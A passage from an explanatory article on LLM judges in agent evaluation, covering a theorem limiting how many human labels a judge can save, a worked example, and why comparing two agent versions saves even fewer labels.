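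GPT-6 Sol was therefore a bad substitute for the database check, though it may have been right about the policy. Before measuring a judge's errors, evaluators have to decide whether they want to claim that an agent completes the task or that it does so within the rules.

### The limit on saving human labels

A new model's own answers are the safest ones to label, but they are also the ones on which a judge saves the least human work. The theorem by Dorner and colleagues, that a judge can save at most half of the labels, has these conditions:

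- Both the true grades and the judge's grades are pass or fail.
- People grade a random sample in which every answer has the same chance of selection.
- The method for combining the grades is unbiased, so it is right on average whatever errors the judge makes.
- The judge's grades are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model's answers.

Under these conditions, the share of labels saved can't exceed the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, which is at most 0.5.

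An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a new model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge is most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers and its ten errors are rejections of right answers. Even then, only half of the 20 rejected answers are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the correct grades is 0.44, so a study that needed 200 human labels would still need about 111. If the judge instead made its ten errors by accepting all the wrong answers, it would accept every answer, and the study would still need all 200 labels even though the judge's accuracy was the same 90%.

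The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four, instead of two. Dorner and colleagues proved this extension for the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, but not for every possible method. Their proof also covers judges that give probabilities.

They also point out ways around the limit. Evaluators could choose which answers people grade instead of sampling them evenly. They could also use judges on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or on tasks with plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The limit often doesn't apply to weaker, cheaper models, which many people need to evaluate.

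Later results suggest that uneven sampling helps only a little. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, estimates from an even random sample had 7.7% more variance than estimates from the best possible allocation of labels. When Li labelled more of the coding tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts, the intervals were slightly wider than with an even sample and the tuned method. Specialised judges may do better, but results from Singh and colleagues imply that these judges need new training data as models improve.

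Li also analyzed the gap between two versions' scores, where the savings are usually smaller still. On AgentRewardBench, using a typical judge could save about 39% of the labels for a single agent's score but only 23% for the gap between two agents. On the coding tasks, the figures were about 12% and 8%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Judges also tend to do worse on those tasks. On AgentRewardBench, they accepted 21.8% of failures on tasks that only one of the two agents solved, compared with 13.0% on tasks that both failed.

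Confirming a small improvement therefore takes a lot of human work. Li considers two versions that differ by five points overall and get different results on a quarter of the tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, evaluators would need trusted grades for both versions on about 305 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they also used a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench, they would still need trusted grades on 276.
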